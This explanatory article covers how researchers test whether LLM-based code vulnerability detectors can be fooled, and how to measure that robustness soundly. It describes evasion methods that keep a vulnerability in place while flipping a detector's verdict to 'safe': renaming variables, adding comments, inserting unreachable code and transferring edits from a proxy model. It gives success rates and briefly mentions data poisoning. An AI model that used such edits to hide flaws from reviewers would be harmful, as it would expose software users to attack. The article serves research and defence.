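# Adversarial robustness of LLM-based software vulnerability detection

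## What is an LLM vulnerability detector, and what does it mean to fool one?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, including source code. An LLM vulnerability detector uses such a model to check whether source code contains a security flaw. Companies run these detectors on new code before adding it to their products, and on old code to find flaws that earlier reviews missed. But whoever wrote the code may want to hide a flaw, and can change how the code looks without changing what it does. If the detector reported the flaw in the original code but labels the edited version safe, the edit has fooled it. Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to keep giving correct verdicts despite such edits.

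### Vulnerabilities and their types

A bug is any fault in a program. A vulnerability is, roughly, a bug that someone can use against the program's security, for instance to read other people's data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on AI systems for code, draw the line in much the same place. Here is a small example in the language C:

```c
int scores[10];

void set_score(int slot, int value) {
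    scores[slot] = value;
}
```

The array `scores` has room for ten numbers, in slots 0 to 9, and the function never checks that `slot` lies in that range. A call with slot 3 works as intended. A call with slot 5000 writes to memory outside the array, which may hold something else entirely. If an outsider can choose the slot, say because the number arrives in a network message, that person can corrupt the program's data and sometimes take control of it. One extra line at the top of the function, a bounds check, repairs the flaw:

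```c
    if (slot < 0 || slot >= 10) return;
```

The original function is dangerous only if an outsider can choose the slot. If every caller checked the number first, the function would do no harm, so the right verdict can depend on code elsewhere in the program. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues review 227 studies and note that most of the common datasets label code one function at a time, which can leave out this context.

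Security researchers sort flaws by type with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list in which broad types contain narrower ones. The function above has an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787. Four other types give an idea of the range:

- CWE-476, null-pointer dereference: the program follows a pointer (a stored memory address) that points to nothing, and usually crashes.
- CWE-416, use-after-free: the program gives a block of memory back and then goes on using it, although the block may by now hold other data.
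- CWE-89, SQL injection: the program pastes a user's text into a database query, and the text can change the query. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, gives the example of a search page written in PHP. The usual repair is a parameterized query, which treats the search term purely as data.
- CWE-862, missing authorisation: the program carries out a request without checking that the person may make it. A customer asks for order 123, to take an example from Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a help page for the company's scanner, and receives someone else's order.

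Readers need different information to recognise each of these types. The out-of-bounds write is contained in a single line. A use-after-free depends on the order of two events that may be far apart in the code. Readers can recognise a missing authorisation check only if they know who should see what.

A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly known flaw in a specific piece of software. Kaniewski and colleagues count more than 40,000 new CVE records in 2024, a volume that largely explains the interest in automatic detection.

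### Static analysis and the kinds of LLM detector

The older way to automate the search is static analysis, which checks code by fixed rules or formal reasoning without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, builds a model of the code and queries it for vulnerability patterns. For `set_score`, a rule could follow the number from the network message to the array and look for a comparison on the way. Such a rule would not depend on the variable's name. However, experts have to write the rules, and Kaniewski and colleagues cite this dependence, along with high false-alarm rates, as a reason so much vulnerability work remains manual.

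LLM detectors replace some or all of the written rules with what a model has learned. In the simplest design, researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model, such as CodeBERT, as a classifier. They replace its output layer with one that gives a verdict, then train it further on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. Fine-tuning on vulnerability data is the most common way to train detectors in the studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, and in 156 of the 227 studies the detector gives only a yes-or-no answer. Unlike a static analyser, the classifier has no rules that anyone wrote or can easily read. It can use any feature that happened to separate vulnerable from safe functions in its training data, which may include variable names, even though they don't cause vulnerabilities.

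A prompted general model needs no such training. The user sends the code with a question in plain language, perhaps adding a few solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The model can explain its answer and handle languages for which nobody has written rules, but its answer may change with the wording of the question. Early results were uneven. In *From Large to Mammoth*, Lin and Mohaisen gave complete files to 21 models, including GPT-4, and found that some configurations did no better than guessing. Their Java files came in pairs, one from before a security repair and one from after, which makes the test hard because the two versions can differ by as little as one bounds check. They also cite an evaluation by Steenhoek and colleagues in which eleven models failed to distinguish buggy functions from their repaired versions 76% of the time. The models in both tests are now several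 generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they do show that a detector can recognise code that looks dangerous without being able to tell whether it is actually vulnerable.

Other systems add components around the model. A retrieval-based detector searches a database for similar code with known flaws, or for descriptions of CWE types, and adds what it finds to the prompt. As with a static analyser's rule set, someone can add an entry for a new kind of flaw without retraining anything, though the model still judges whether the entry applies. A multi-agent detector divides the work among several instances of a model. Kaniewski and colleagues describe one that Widyasari and colleagues based on a courtroom, in which one agent plays the security researcher, another plays the code's author, a third moderates, and a review board gives the verdict.

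The most capable design is a coding agent, a model that opens files and runs tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the last. For `set_score`, an agent can look up the callers and see whether they check the slot. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner, works across up to eight repositories (stores of a project's code and its history). According to Anthropic, it follows data from file to file, reviews its own findings before reporting them, and attaches a CWE number where one fits. It also writes a threat model, a description of how the software runs and who can reach it, and uses it to rate findings.

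According to Anthropic's help page, two scans of the same code can give different results, unlike with static analysis, because the agent adapts its analysis on each run. This complicates any test of robustness: if a static analyser changes its verdict after an edit, the edit is the cause, but an agent's verdict could also have changed by chance. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent's wider view also makes it harder to fool.

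### Where detectors review code in late 2026

Most of these products work on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. Other people or automatic checks review a pull request before it merges into the main code.

GitHub made its AI Scan generally available for pull requests on October 15, 2026. It runs automatically alongside CodeQL and covers languages and frameworks that CodeQL does not, including PHP, shell scripts and Dockerfiles. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) states that the findings are advisory, so they do not fail the code scanning check and cannot block a merge. The scan does not run on pull requests from forks, the separate copies through which outsiders usually contribute to open-source projects. Pogorelec reports GitHub's internal count of more than 200 million vulnerabilities detected from January through October 2026, but this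 count does not separate the language model's findings from those of CodeQL.

OpenAI's Codex Security Cloud reviews new commits (saved changes) in GitHub repositories and prepares fixes for people to check (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*). Claude Security entered public beta in April 2026. By October, according to Anthropic, thousands of organisations had used it to find more than a million vulnerabilities. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*). Claude Security now also works inside pull requests through GitHub's automation service (Smith, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*). Anthropic runs a separate free service for established open-source projects. Anthropic staff had reviewed over 6,000 vulnerability reports by October 2026, but maintainers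 can choose to receive the model's reports without human review (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*).

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model can approve pull requests where a team's policy allows (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). The policy is a file in the repository that sets how many people must approve a change to a given part of the code and where the model may approve (Anthropic, *Claude Approvals*). Teams can tie approval to the findings of the automatic code review, and they can set the repository's rules so that no change merges without the model's approval. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observation-only mode (Pogorelec, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). GitHub had given its Copilot assistant a similar power to approve in September (Cornelißen, *Claude Ship*, 2026).

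The harm a fooled detector can do depends on whether it advises on changes or approves them. If it only advises, a missed flaw still has to get past whoever reviews the change, although a clean report may make that person less careful. If a policy lets the model approve changes alone, a missed flaw can reach the product without human review. Academic papers tend to assume that no human checks the detector's verdict, which is true of some late-2026 products under some settings but not of GitHub's AI Scan.

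### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable, with these (invented) results:

| | Detector flags it | Detector calls it safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe samples that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable, here 80 of 170, or about 47%.

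Precision depends heavily on how common vulnerabilities are. In a set of 1,000 functions with only 10 vulnerable ones, the same detector would flag about 8 of the vulnerable functions and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Its recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged, but its precision drops to about 7%, so a developer who checks every warning would find that more than nine in ten are false. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of vulnerable samples is also known. Recall alone can also mislead, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%.

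An adversary's edits move functions from the top left cell to the one beside it. If the edits succeed on 40 of the 80 vulnerabilities that the detector had caught, recall falls from 80% to 40%. The attack success rate is 50%, because it counts only vulnerabilities the detector caught before the edits. The false-alarm rate does not change. Nobody could have predicted the drop in recall from the detector's results on clean code, meaning code before any adversarial edit.

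### The same program, a different verdict

Now rename one variable in the bounds-check example:

```c
void set_score(int position, int value) {
    scores[position] = value;
}
```

The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, produces the same instructions for both versions because a local variable's name is only a label. A position of 5000 therefore overwrites the same memory as a slot of 5000 did. The vulnerability depends on what the program does, so a verdict that was correct for the first version is also correct for the second.

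A semantics-preserving edit changes a program's code without changing its behaviour. The detector's verdict on code *x* is *f*(*x*), and *x*′ is the code after such an edit. A flip occurs when *x* is vulnerable, *f*(*x*) is "vulnerable" and *f*(*x*′) is "safe". If the detector had already missed the flaw in *x*, the edit did not change the verdict, so there is no flip.

Static rules that follow the data get this case right by construction. A language model has no such guarantee, because the names are part of the text it takes as input. It is reasonable for a model to use them, since names written without intent to deceive show a human reader what the programmer had in mind and are decent evidence about what the code does. They become unreliable when someone chooses them to influence the detector.

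Before LLM detectors existed, researchers had found that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a neural network mislabel it. Code can't be changed so gradually, because a variable name is either one word or another, and a careless change stops the program from working. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) only renamed variables and added unused ones, choosing the changes with the network's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to each part of its input. Across three kinds of network, in Java and C#, they could force some wrong answer up to 94% of the time and a specific wrong answer up to 89% of the time. The networks were trained to predict a function's name or pick the right variable for a gap in the code, and none was an LLM or a vulnerability detector. But Yefet and colleagues warned that a malicious developer, inside a company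 or an open-source project, could use the method to slip bugs past a bug-finding model.

### What the adversary wants and knows

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) defines this developer more precisely for LLM detectors. The adversary controls code that contains a vulnerability and that the detector already flags, and tries to get it past the scan by editing only the source, with the vulnerability left intact. Wu and colleagues list other attacks on detectors, such as data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to overlook certain flaws, and attacks with the opposite aim, which overwhelm human analysts with false alarms. A flip involves neither, because the attacker changes only the code being scanned to get a vulnerability past an unmodified model.

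What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they know about the model. Someone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can compute which changes push the verdict towards "safe". This is the white-box case, and it is realistic wherever a company builds its detector on a model that anyone can download. Sun and colleagues note that even when the weights are public, the computation may require more computing power than most attackers have.

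Vendors usually keep the weights of commercial models private. Yefet and colleagues point out that an adversary who can submit code and see the verdicts can train an imitation on enough of them, then attack the imitation as if it were the original. An adversary with neither weights nor verdicts can prepare edits against some other model and hope that they transfer, meaning that the target shares the weakness. A white-box test, which uses the target's weights, comes closer to the worst case, while a transfer test indicates what an attacker without access to the target might achieve.

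Sun and colleagues' threat model excludes human reviewers and systems that combine an LLM with static analysis. A flip in a test like theirs is therefore a failure of the language model alone, and a CodeQL rule or a human reviewer might still catch the flaw. But GitHub introduced AI Scan for languages that CodeQL does not cover, such as PHP, so a pull request in PHP has no CodeQL result to fall back on.

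## How is robustness tested and measured?

To test a detector's robustness, researchers run it on functions labelled as vulnerable. They then edit each function in a way that should not change what the program does, run the detector again and count how many verdicts change. A changed verdict is evidence that the edit hid a vulnerability from the detector only if the function was vulnerable to begin with, the edit preserved its behaviour, and the verdict would have stayed the same without the edit. Researchers who later checked widely used datasets and published edits found that many did not meet these conditions.

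### From single flips to rates

Suppose a test contains *N* vulnerable functions, of which the detector flags *D* on clean code, so that its recall is *D*/*N*. Let *F* be the number of those *D* functions that flip under one particular edit, and *U* the number that flip under at least one of several edits. Sun and colleagues build their measures from these counts:

- Attack success rate of one edit = *F* / *D*
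- Attack success rate under any edit = *U* / *D*
- Complete resistance = (*D* − *U*) / *D*
- Loss of recall = *U* / *N*

An attacker needs only one edit that works and can choose a different one for each function, so the share of functions for which at least one edit succeeds matters more than the success rate of each individual edit. Complete resistance, the share of functions for which every edit fails, is 100% minus the first figure.

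In one study, GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, flagged 3,681 of 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions in their original form. The researchers then tried five kinds of edit: renaming a variable, adding a comment, two kinds of insertion that the compiler drops before it generates instructions, and adding a block of code that can never run. For 1,621 of the detected functions (44.04%), at least one of the five edits caused the model to stop flagging the function as vulnerable.

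| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on clean code | 3,681 / 5,000 | 73.6% |
| Attack success rate under any edit | 1,621 / 3,681 | 44.0% |
| Complete resistance | 2,060 / 3,681 | 56.0% |
| Recall after the edits | 2,060 / 5,000 | 41.2% |
| Loss of recall | 1,621 / 5,000 | 32.4 points |

The combined success rate of 44.0% can't be calculated from the five edits' individual rates, which ranged from 10.6% to 28.1%, because it depends on how much the sets of functions they flipped overlap. It would have been 28.1% if the weaker edits had flipped only functions that the strongest one also flipped, and 96.3%, the sum of the five rates, if no two edits had flipped the same function. Adding a sixth edit could lower complete resistance but not raise it, so complete-resistance figures are comparable only if they come from the same set of edits.

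The success rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing by all 5,000 functions instead of the 3,681 detected ones would have lowered it from 44.0% to 32.4%. Loss of recall is measured over all 5,000, which makes weak detectors look robust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model in the same test, flagged only 22.4% of the vulnerable functions on clean code, so it could lose at most 22.4 points, no matter how often the edits changed its answers. Recall on clean code cannot substitute for a robustness test either. Wu and colleagues compared six LLMs with an older fine-tuned model and found little correlation between accuracy on clean code and robustness.

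A test also needs a rule for answers that are neither "vulnerable" nor "safe". Sun and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the model returns a well-formed "safe" verdict, so refusals and garbled output count as failed edits. This rule hardly affected their results, since more than 99.9% of answers were well formed. It would be the wrong rule for a company whose software lets code through whenever the model fails to give a verdict.

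### Why a test needs safe code

A detector that labels all code "vulnerable" would score perfectly on both recall and complete resistance, because no edit can change its answer. It would be useless, but a test containing only vulnerable functions would rank it first.

GPT-5-mini flagged 272 of 500 safe functions (54.4%). It flagged only 41.2% of the vulnerable functions after the attacker's edits, so it was less likely to flag an edited vulnerable function than an ordinary safe one. CodeAstra, a model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the safe ones. Since its verdicts on unedited code were almost uninformative, it makes little sense to ask how robust they are. GPT-5-mini's tendency to flag code regardless of whether it is safe may raise its resistance score, but can't fully explain it, because CodeAstra flags even more safe code and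 still resists almost none of the attacks.

Sun and colleagues also applied their edits to the safe functions. Every safe function that a model had labelled correctly on clean code was still labelled safe after the edits, including all 228 for GPT-5-mini. They take this as evidence that the edits do not just change verdicts at random. The evidence is weak because the edits were designed to push verdicts towards "safe", and these functions were already labelled safe. The 272 safe functions that GPT-5-mini had wrongly flagged would be more informative. If their verdicts flipped as often as those for the vulnerable functions, the edits would be pushing verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the code was vulnerable.

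Capping the false alarm rate keeps a detector from raising its recall by flagging many more safe functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, sets each detector's decision threshold so that it flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measures the share of vulnerable functions it misses. This share is called the Vulnerability Detection Score, and lower is better. CodeBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier, had a seemingly respectable F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 62.9% on an older dataset, BigVul, but it missed 81.8% of the vulnerabilities when false alarms were capped at 0.5%. A robustness test could use the same threshold before and after an edit to the code and compare the misses. This requires a detector that outputs a score, and a prompted model that answers only yes or no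 has no threshold to adjust.

Edits can even raise recall. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested its detector, which first cuts code down to the parts relevant to a possible flaw, on PrimeVul functions rewritten without changing their behaviour. Recall rose and precision fell because the detector flagged both vulnerable and safe code more often. A test on vulnerable samples alone would have made this look like an improvement.

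### Checking that an edit is harmless

Tools that automatically swap one kind of loop for another or reorder two statements can accidentally change what the code does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 supposedly semantics-preserving edits from 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them, using code shared by four of the publications, and inspected up to 20 edited functions for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's behavior. Because the sample comes from only four publications, it doesn't give an error rate for the whole field. But if a detector changes its verdict after a faulty edit, that may not show a lack of robustness, since the edit may have removed the vulnerability or broken the program.

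The weakest check is parsing, which confirms that the edited text still follows the grammar of the programming language. Functions in research datasets usually come without the rest of their project, so many contain errors before editing. Sun and colleagues therefore counted an edit as valid if it added no syntax errors, and about 99.5% of their edited functions passed.

Compiling is a stricter test because the compiler also checks that names and types fit together. On 1,434 functions that compile on their own, the edited code compiled every time for four of the five kinds of edit. After renaming, it compiled 90.9% of the time, and the 131 failures came from new names that clashed with names in C's standard libraries. Sun and colleagues counted those cases as failed attacks.

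A program can pass both checks and still behave differently from the original. For example, the repaired version of `set_score` rejects any slot with `slot >= 10`. If this condition is changed to `slot > 10`, the code still parses and compiles, but a call with slot 10 now writes just past the end of the array.

Running both versions on the same inputs would catch that mistake if the inputs include slot 10. Ordinary test suites tend to exercise a program's intended behavior, so they may never reach the flaw. A robustness test needs an input that triggers the vulnerability both before and after the edit. A clean run without such an input proves little. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a BigVul entry that contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The extract compiles and runs without fault because the invalid memory access is in the missing part.

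A proof that an edit preserves a program's behavior covers every possible input. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically, but a short argument is often enough for a particular edit. For example, the compiler discards comments, so an ordinary comment cannot change what the compiled program does. Another way to check an individual edit is to compile both versions. If the compiler's output is identical, the machine executes the same code.

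Sun and colleagues described evasion as "semantics-preserving" in the title of the first version of their paper, from February 2026, but changed this to "syntax- and compilation-preserving" in the revised version. They explain in the revision that their checks certify only those two properties, because datasets of isolated functions lack what is needed to run the code. Changes to comments and other text that the compiler drops should also preserve semantics, since that text doesn't affect the compiled program. Renaming relies more on the checks, because a name that clashes with another can change which variable the code refers to.

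### Wrong labels, copies and leaks

Most large datasets of vulnerable code come from commits that repaired a security flaw. BigVul and DiverseVul, two of the most popular, label the earlier version of every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable. But developers often change other things in the same commit. Zhang and Chen examined one repair to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, but only one contained the flaw, an out-of-bounds write. The other three only gained lines that print debugging messages.

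Ding and colleagues (2024) showed how common such errors were by having three annotators examine samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable and, for some datasets, by also using an earlier audit. Their own dataset, PrimeVul, was meant to reduce these errors through automatic labelling. It labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one that the security commit changed, or if the public description of the flaw points to it. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, spent more than 150 hours reading 300 functions from three datasets and reached similar results for BigVul and DiverseVul.

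By October 2026, coding agents could check whole datasets by running the code. Zhang and Chen had Claude Opus 5.0 rebuild the historical version of each program, look for an input that triggers the alleged flaw, and run that input on both the vulnerable and the repaired version. They did this for all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. In the table, "unresolved" means that the evidence was inconclusive or that the agent could not run the program.

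| Dataset | Correct in small samples (Ding and colleagues) | Correct among 100 (Risse and colleagues) | Confirmed by execution (Zhang and Chen) | Label rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | not examined | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

Zhang and Chen reviewed a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts and supported 90% to 92% of its confirmations, depending on the dataset. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77% of functions, about as often as two teams of human experts agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since Zhang and Chen accept any real defect in the function, not only the reported flaw.

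Wrong labels distort robustness figures. Sun and colleagues drew 3,000 of their 5,000 functions from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. If the shares in the table hold for their selection, about 75% of the functions are confirmed as vulnerable, about 12% are probably not vulnerable, and the rest are uncertain. This estimate is rough because they removed duplicates and long functions before sampling. When a detector flags a safe function mislabelled as vulnerable, the result is counted as a correct detection. If an edit then changes the verdict to "safe", it is counted as a successful attack, even though the new verdict is correct.

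Mislabelled data can also inflate the measured performance of a detector trained on it. Zhang and Chen rescored the existing BigVul predictions of LineVul, a fine-tuned classifier, against the corrected labels, and its precision fell from 91% to 47%. LineVul had apparently learned in part to recognise functions changed in security commits, whether or not they contain the flaw.

Duplicates can also inflate scores, because a detector may have memorized a test function that appears in its training data. Ding and colleagues found exact copies of training functions among 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, another vulnerability dataset. Random splitting also let detectors train on newer code and be tested on older code, sometimes with the repaired version of a function in the training data and the vulnerable version in the test data. PrimeVul excludes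 the copies and splits the data by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing. StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul. Its score fell to 3.1% when it was tested on PrimeVul instead, and was only 18.1% when it was both trained and tested on PrimeVul.

Sorting by date does not prevent test examples from appearing in an LLM's general training data. PrimeVul has been public since 2024, and most of its code for longer, so a model released in 2026 may well have seen both the vulnerable functions and their repairs. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an LLM-based system for finding vulnerabilities, warns for this reason that a high benchmark score may reflect memorisation. The effect on a robustness test is harder to predict. If a model recognises the original code, an edit could change its verdict because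 the model no longer recognises the text. The test would then overstate how much the edit harms detection on code the model has never seen.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

A good detector's prediction should stay the same when an edit leaves a vulnerability in place and change when an edit removes it. Risse and Böhme (2023) formalize this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Let *g*(*c*) be the true label of code *c*, and *t*(*c*) the code after an edit. A semantics-preserving edit keeps the label, so *g*(*t*(*c*)) = *g*(*c*), while a label-inverting edit changes it, so *g*(*t*(*c*)) ≠ *g*(*c*). The most natural label-inverting edit is the developers' own repair. Risse and Böhme assembled 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable and half their repaired versions, and found that six leading detectors of the time could not distinguish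 the two.

Ding and colleagues proposed scoring each pair as a unit. A detector can get both verdicts right, flag both versions, clear both, or reverse the two verdicts. The detector that always answers "vulnerable" has complete resistance to attack but gets no pair right, because it flags both versions every time.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, calculated how a detector that ignores the code would score on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. If it flags each function with probability *p*, it gets a pair right, flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the repaired one, with probability *p*(1 − *p*). It gets a pair backwards with the same probability. They therefore subtract the number of backwards pairs from the number of correct ones, so that such a detector scores zero on average for every *p*.

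A detector that ignores the code can raise its F1 score, but not its expected net score, by flagging more functions. If half the functions are vulnerable and the detector flags a fraction *p* of them all at random, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is *p*, so F1 = 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). This reaches 0.67 when the detector flags everything. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.67 on 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled from several sources. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, only the vulnerable version in 11%, and only the repaired version in 2%, for a net score of 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.09. The best net score among the seven hosted models was 0.22, from Grok 4.3. The researchers tested 68 models, most of them open models with at most 36 billion parameters, and could not distinguish the net scores of 37 from zero.

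Newer models may do better, and all of these models were given single functions without the rest of the program. Still, the results affect how to interpret any robustness figure. If a model gives the same verdict before and after the flaw is repaired, its verdict depends on something other than the flaw, so a stable verdict under harmless edits doesn't show that it detects the flaw reliably.

### Missing context and yes-or-no answers

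Whether `set_score` is dangerous depends on its callers, and this is typical. Risse and colleagues read 300 functions and found that 151 were vulnerable. Confirming each of the 151 required information from outside the function, most often the behaviour of another function or the values that callers could pass in. Many functions labelled safe would also be vulnerable if another part of the program called them unsafely. Yet 88% of the 81 papers the researchers surveyed from leading conferences and journals treated detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

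Detectors can score well on such a question without recognizing vulnerabilities. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, and it did about as well as the leading detectors of the time. Word counts don't show the order of statements, let alone whether a check is missing.

A function on its own may nevertheless contain more evidence than detectors use. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models, the numbers a model computes while processing the code. On pairs of similar length, it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The models' written verdicts did little or no better than chance. The classifier may only be detecting an extra check in the repaired version. Such a check is often a good clue, but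 detecting it does not require understanding the flaw.

Missing context makes a flipped prediction harder to interpret in a robustness test. If a function's code is not enough to determine whether it is vulnerable, the detector has to guess how the rest of the program behaves, perhaps from a variable name. The flip still shows that an attacker can influence that guess, but not that the same change would fool a detector with access to the function's callers.

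Some newer datasets supply the missing code. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes JitVul as containing 879 vulnerable functions across 91 CWE types, along with their repaired versions, callers and callees. *VulContextBench* (2026), which has labels audited by its makers, tests how well a coding agent can find the relevant code in a repository by itself. A benchmark like this could distinguish between edits that keep an agent from opening the right file and edits that mislead it once the file is open.

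A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show why the detector reached it. Suppose a function has a use-after-free, and after an edit the detector still answers "vulnerable" but now flags a harmless line elsewhere. A developer would look in the wrong place, yet the test would count the detector as having resisted the attack. The detectors in Sun and colleagues' experiment had to name a suspicious variable along with their verdict, but only the verdict decided whether an attack had succeeded. When a detector's false-alarm rate is as high as GPT-5-mini's, some of its correct verdicts on vulnerable functions are probably accidental.

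*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring models to explain where the flaw is and what kind it is. An explanation earns the full two points only if it gives the correct type, location and root cause. A generic warning that mentions nothing specific to the code earns none. Scoring explanations this way before and after an edit would detect attacks that degrade the explanation even when the model still labels the code "vulnerable".

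### Telling an effect from chance

Since an LLM detector's verdicts can vary from run to run, some of the changes after an edit may be due to chance. McNemar's test is the standard way to check for this when the same functions go through a detector twice. Take 200 vulnerable functions, with these invented results:

| | Flagged after the edit | Called safe after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
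| Flagged before | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Called safe before | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

Recall fell from 70% to 61%. McNemar's test ignores the 158 functions whose verdict stayed the same and looks at the 42 that changed. If the edit had no effect on recall, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and one would expect about 21 of each. The test statistic measures how far the actual split of 30 and 12 is from an even one:

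(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20 and a value of 7.7 or more about one time in 180, so the edit very probably lowered recall.

If 70 functions had instead changed to "safe" and 52 to "vulnerable", recall would again have fallen from 70% to 61%, but the statistic would be only 324 / 122 ≈ 2.7, well within what chance produces. The attack success rate, however, would have risen from 21% (30 of 140) to 50% (70 of 140). An erratic detector can therefore have a high attack success rate even when there is little evidence that the edit had any effect. The attack success rate leaves out the functions that changed from "safe" to "vulnerable", which are the warning sign that the detector is erratic.

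The problem grows when a test counts success under any of several edits, because each edit is another run in which the verdict can flip by chance. If a detector randomly calls a flagged function safe 5% of the time, about 23% of flagged functions will flip at least once in five runs. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4o with its random variation turned off, and found that turning it up changed their results by only 1.8 percentage points. OpenAI did not let users change this setting for GPT-5-mini, so an unknown part of its 44.0% may be due to chance. Running the clean code five more times would show how large that part is. Cichoń and Dmitruk reduced the problem by running every function three times and taking the majority verdict.

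Researchers who make many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance. The study of interprocedural context used McNemar's test to compare each model's verdicts with and without the code of neighbouring functions. This meant three comparisons per model, so the study applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction to the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.005, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and the procedure stops there. The correction matters even more when researchers break results down by CWE type, where samples are often small.

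### Why a fixed set of edits gives a lower bound

A static test uses a list of edits drawn up in advance. A real attacker can use everything on the list and anything else that keeps the program working. Every function that flips under the list also flips for this attacker, so the attacker's success rate is at least as high as the test's:

*U*(edits on the list) / *D* ≤ *U*(all edits open to the attacker) / *D*

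*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers attacks on language models more generally, likewise treats the attack success rate as an estimate that applies to one fixed family of attacks and depends on what counts as success.

Sun and colleagues found that renaming variables flipped 26.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detections when the names were prepared against a smaller model, and 92.6% when they were prepared against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself. The second figure is a lower bound on how many detections renaming can flip, because a more thorough search might find names that work on the remaining 7.4%. Sun and colleagues call it an upper bound. But for some other models and edits, text prepared against the smaller model worked better than text prepared against the target, so their search did not always find the best attack.

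The inequality assumes that every recorded flip is genuine. Mislabelled functions, faulty edits and random changes in the detector's verdict can all inflate the measured rate. A published success rate can therefore overstate the effect of the tested edits even while it understates what a determined attacker could do.

A static list of edits is particularly misleading for judging a defence, because the defence may have been tuned to exactly those edits. To guard against this, Risse and Böhme proposed training detectors on one kind of edit and testing them on another. They tried this with 11 edits, six detectors and two datasets. Extra training restored about two thirds of the lost performance when the test data contained the same edit as the training data, but when the edits differed, the detectors did worse on average than with no extra training. An adaptive test goes further, since the tester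 revises the edits after seeing how the defended detector responds.

### Elements of a sound test

The proposals come from separate groups, and most address one weakness each.

| Element | What it guards against | Who proposed or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels confirmed by running the code | Flips on functions that were never vulnerable | Zhang and Chen |
| No copies, and a split by date | Detection by memory | Ding and colleagues |
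| Manual inspection of edited code | Edits that change behaviour | Hort and colleagues |
| Misses measured at a capped false-alarm rate | Detectors that flag nearly everything | Ding and colleagues |
| Repaired versions of the same functions | Verdicts unrelated to the flaw | Risse and Böhme; scoring by pair from Ding and colleagues; net score from Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Complete resistance across several edits | Strength against one edit only | Sun and colleagues |
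| Code from the rest of the program | Questions that a single function cannot settle | JitVul; *VulContextBench* |
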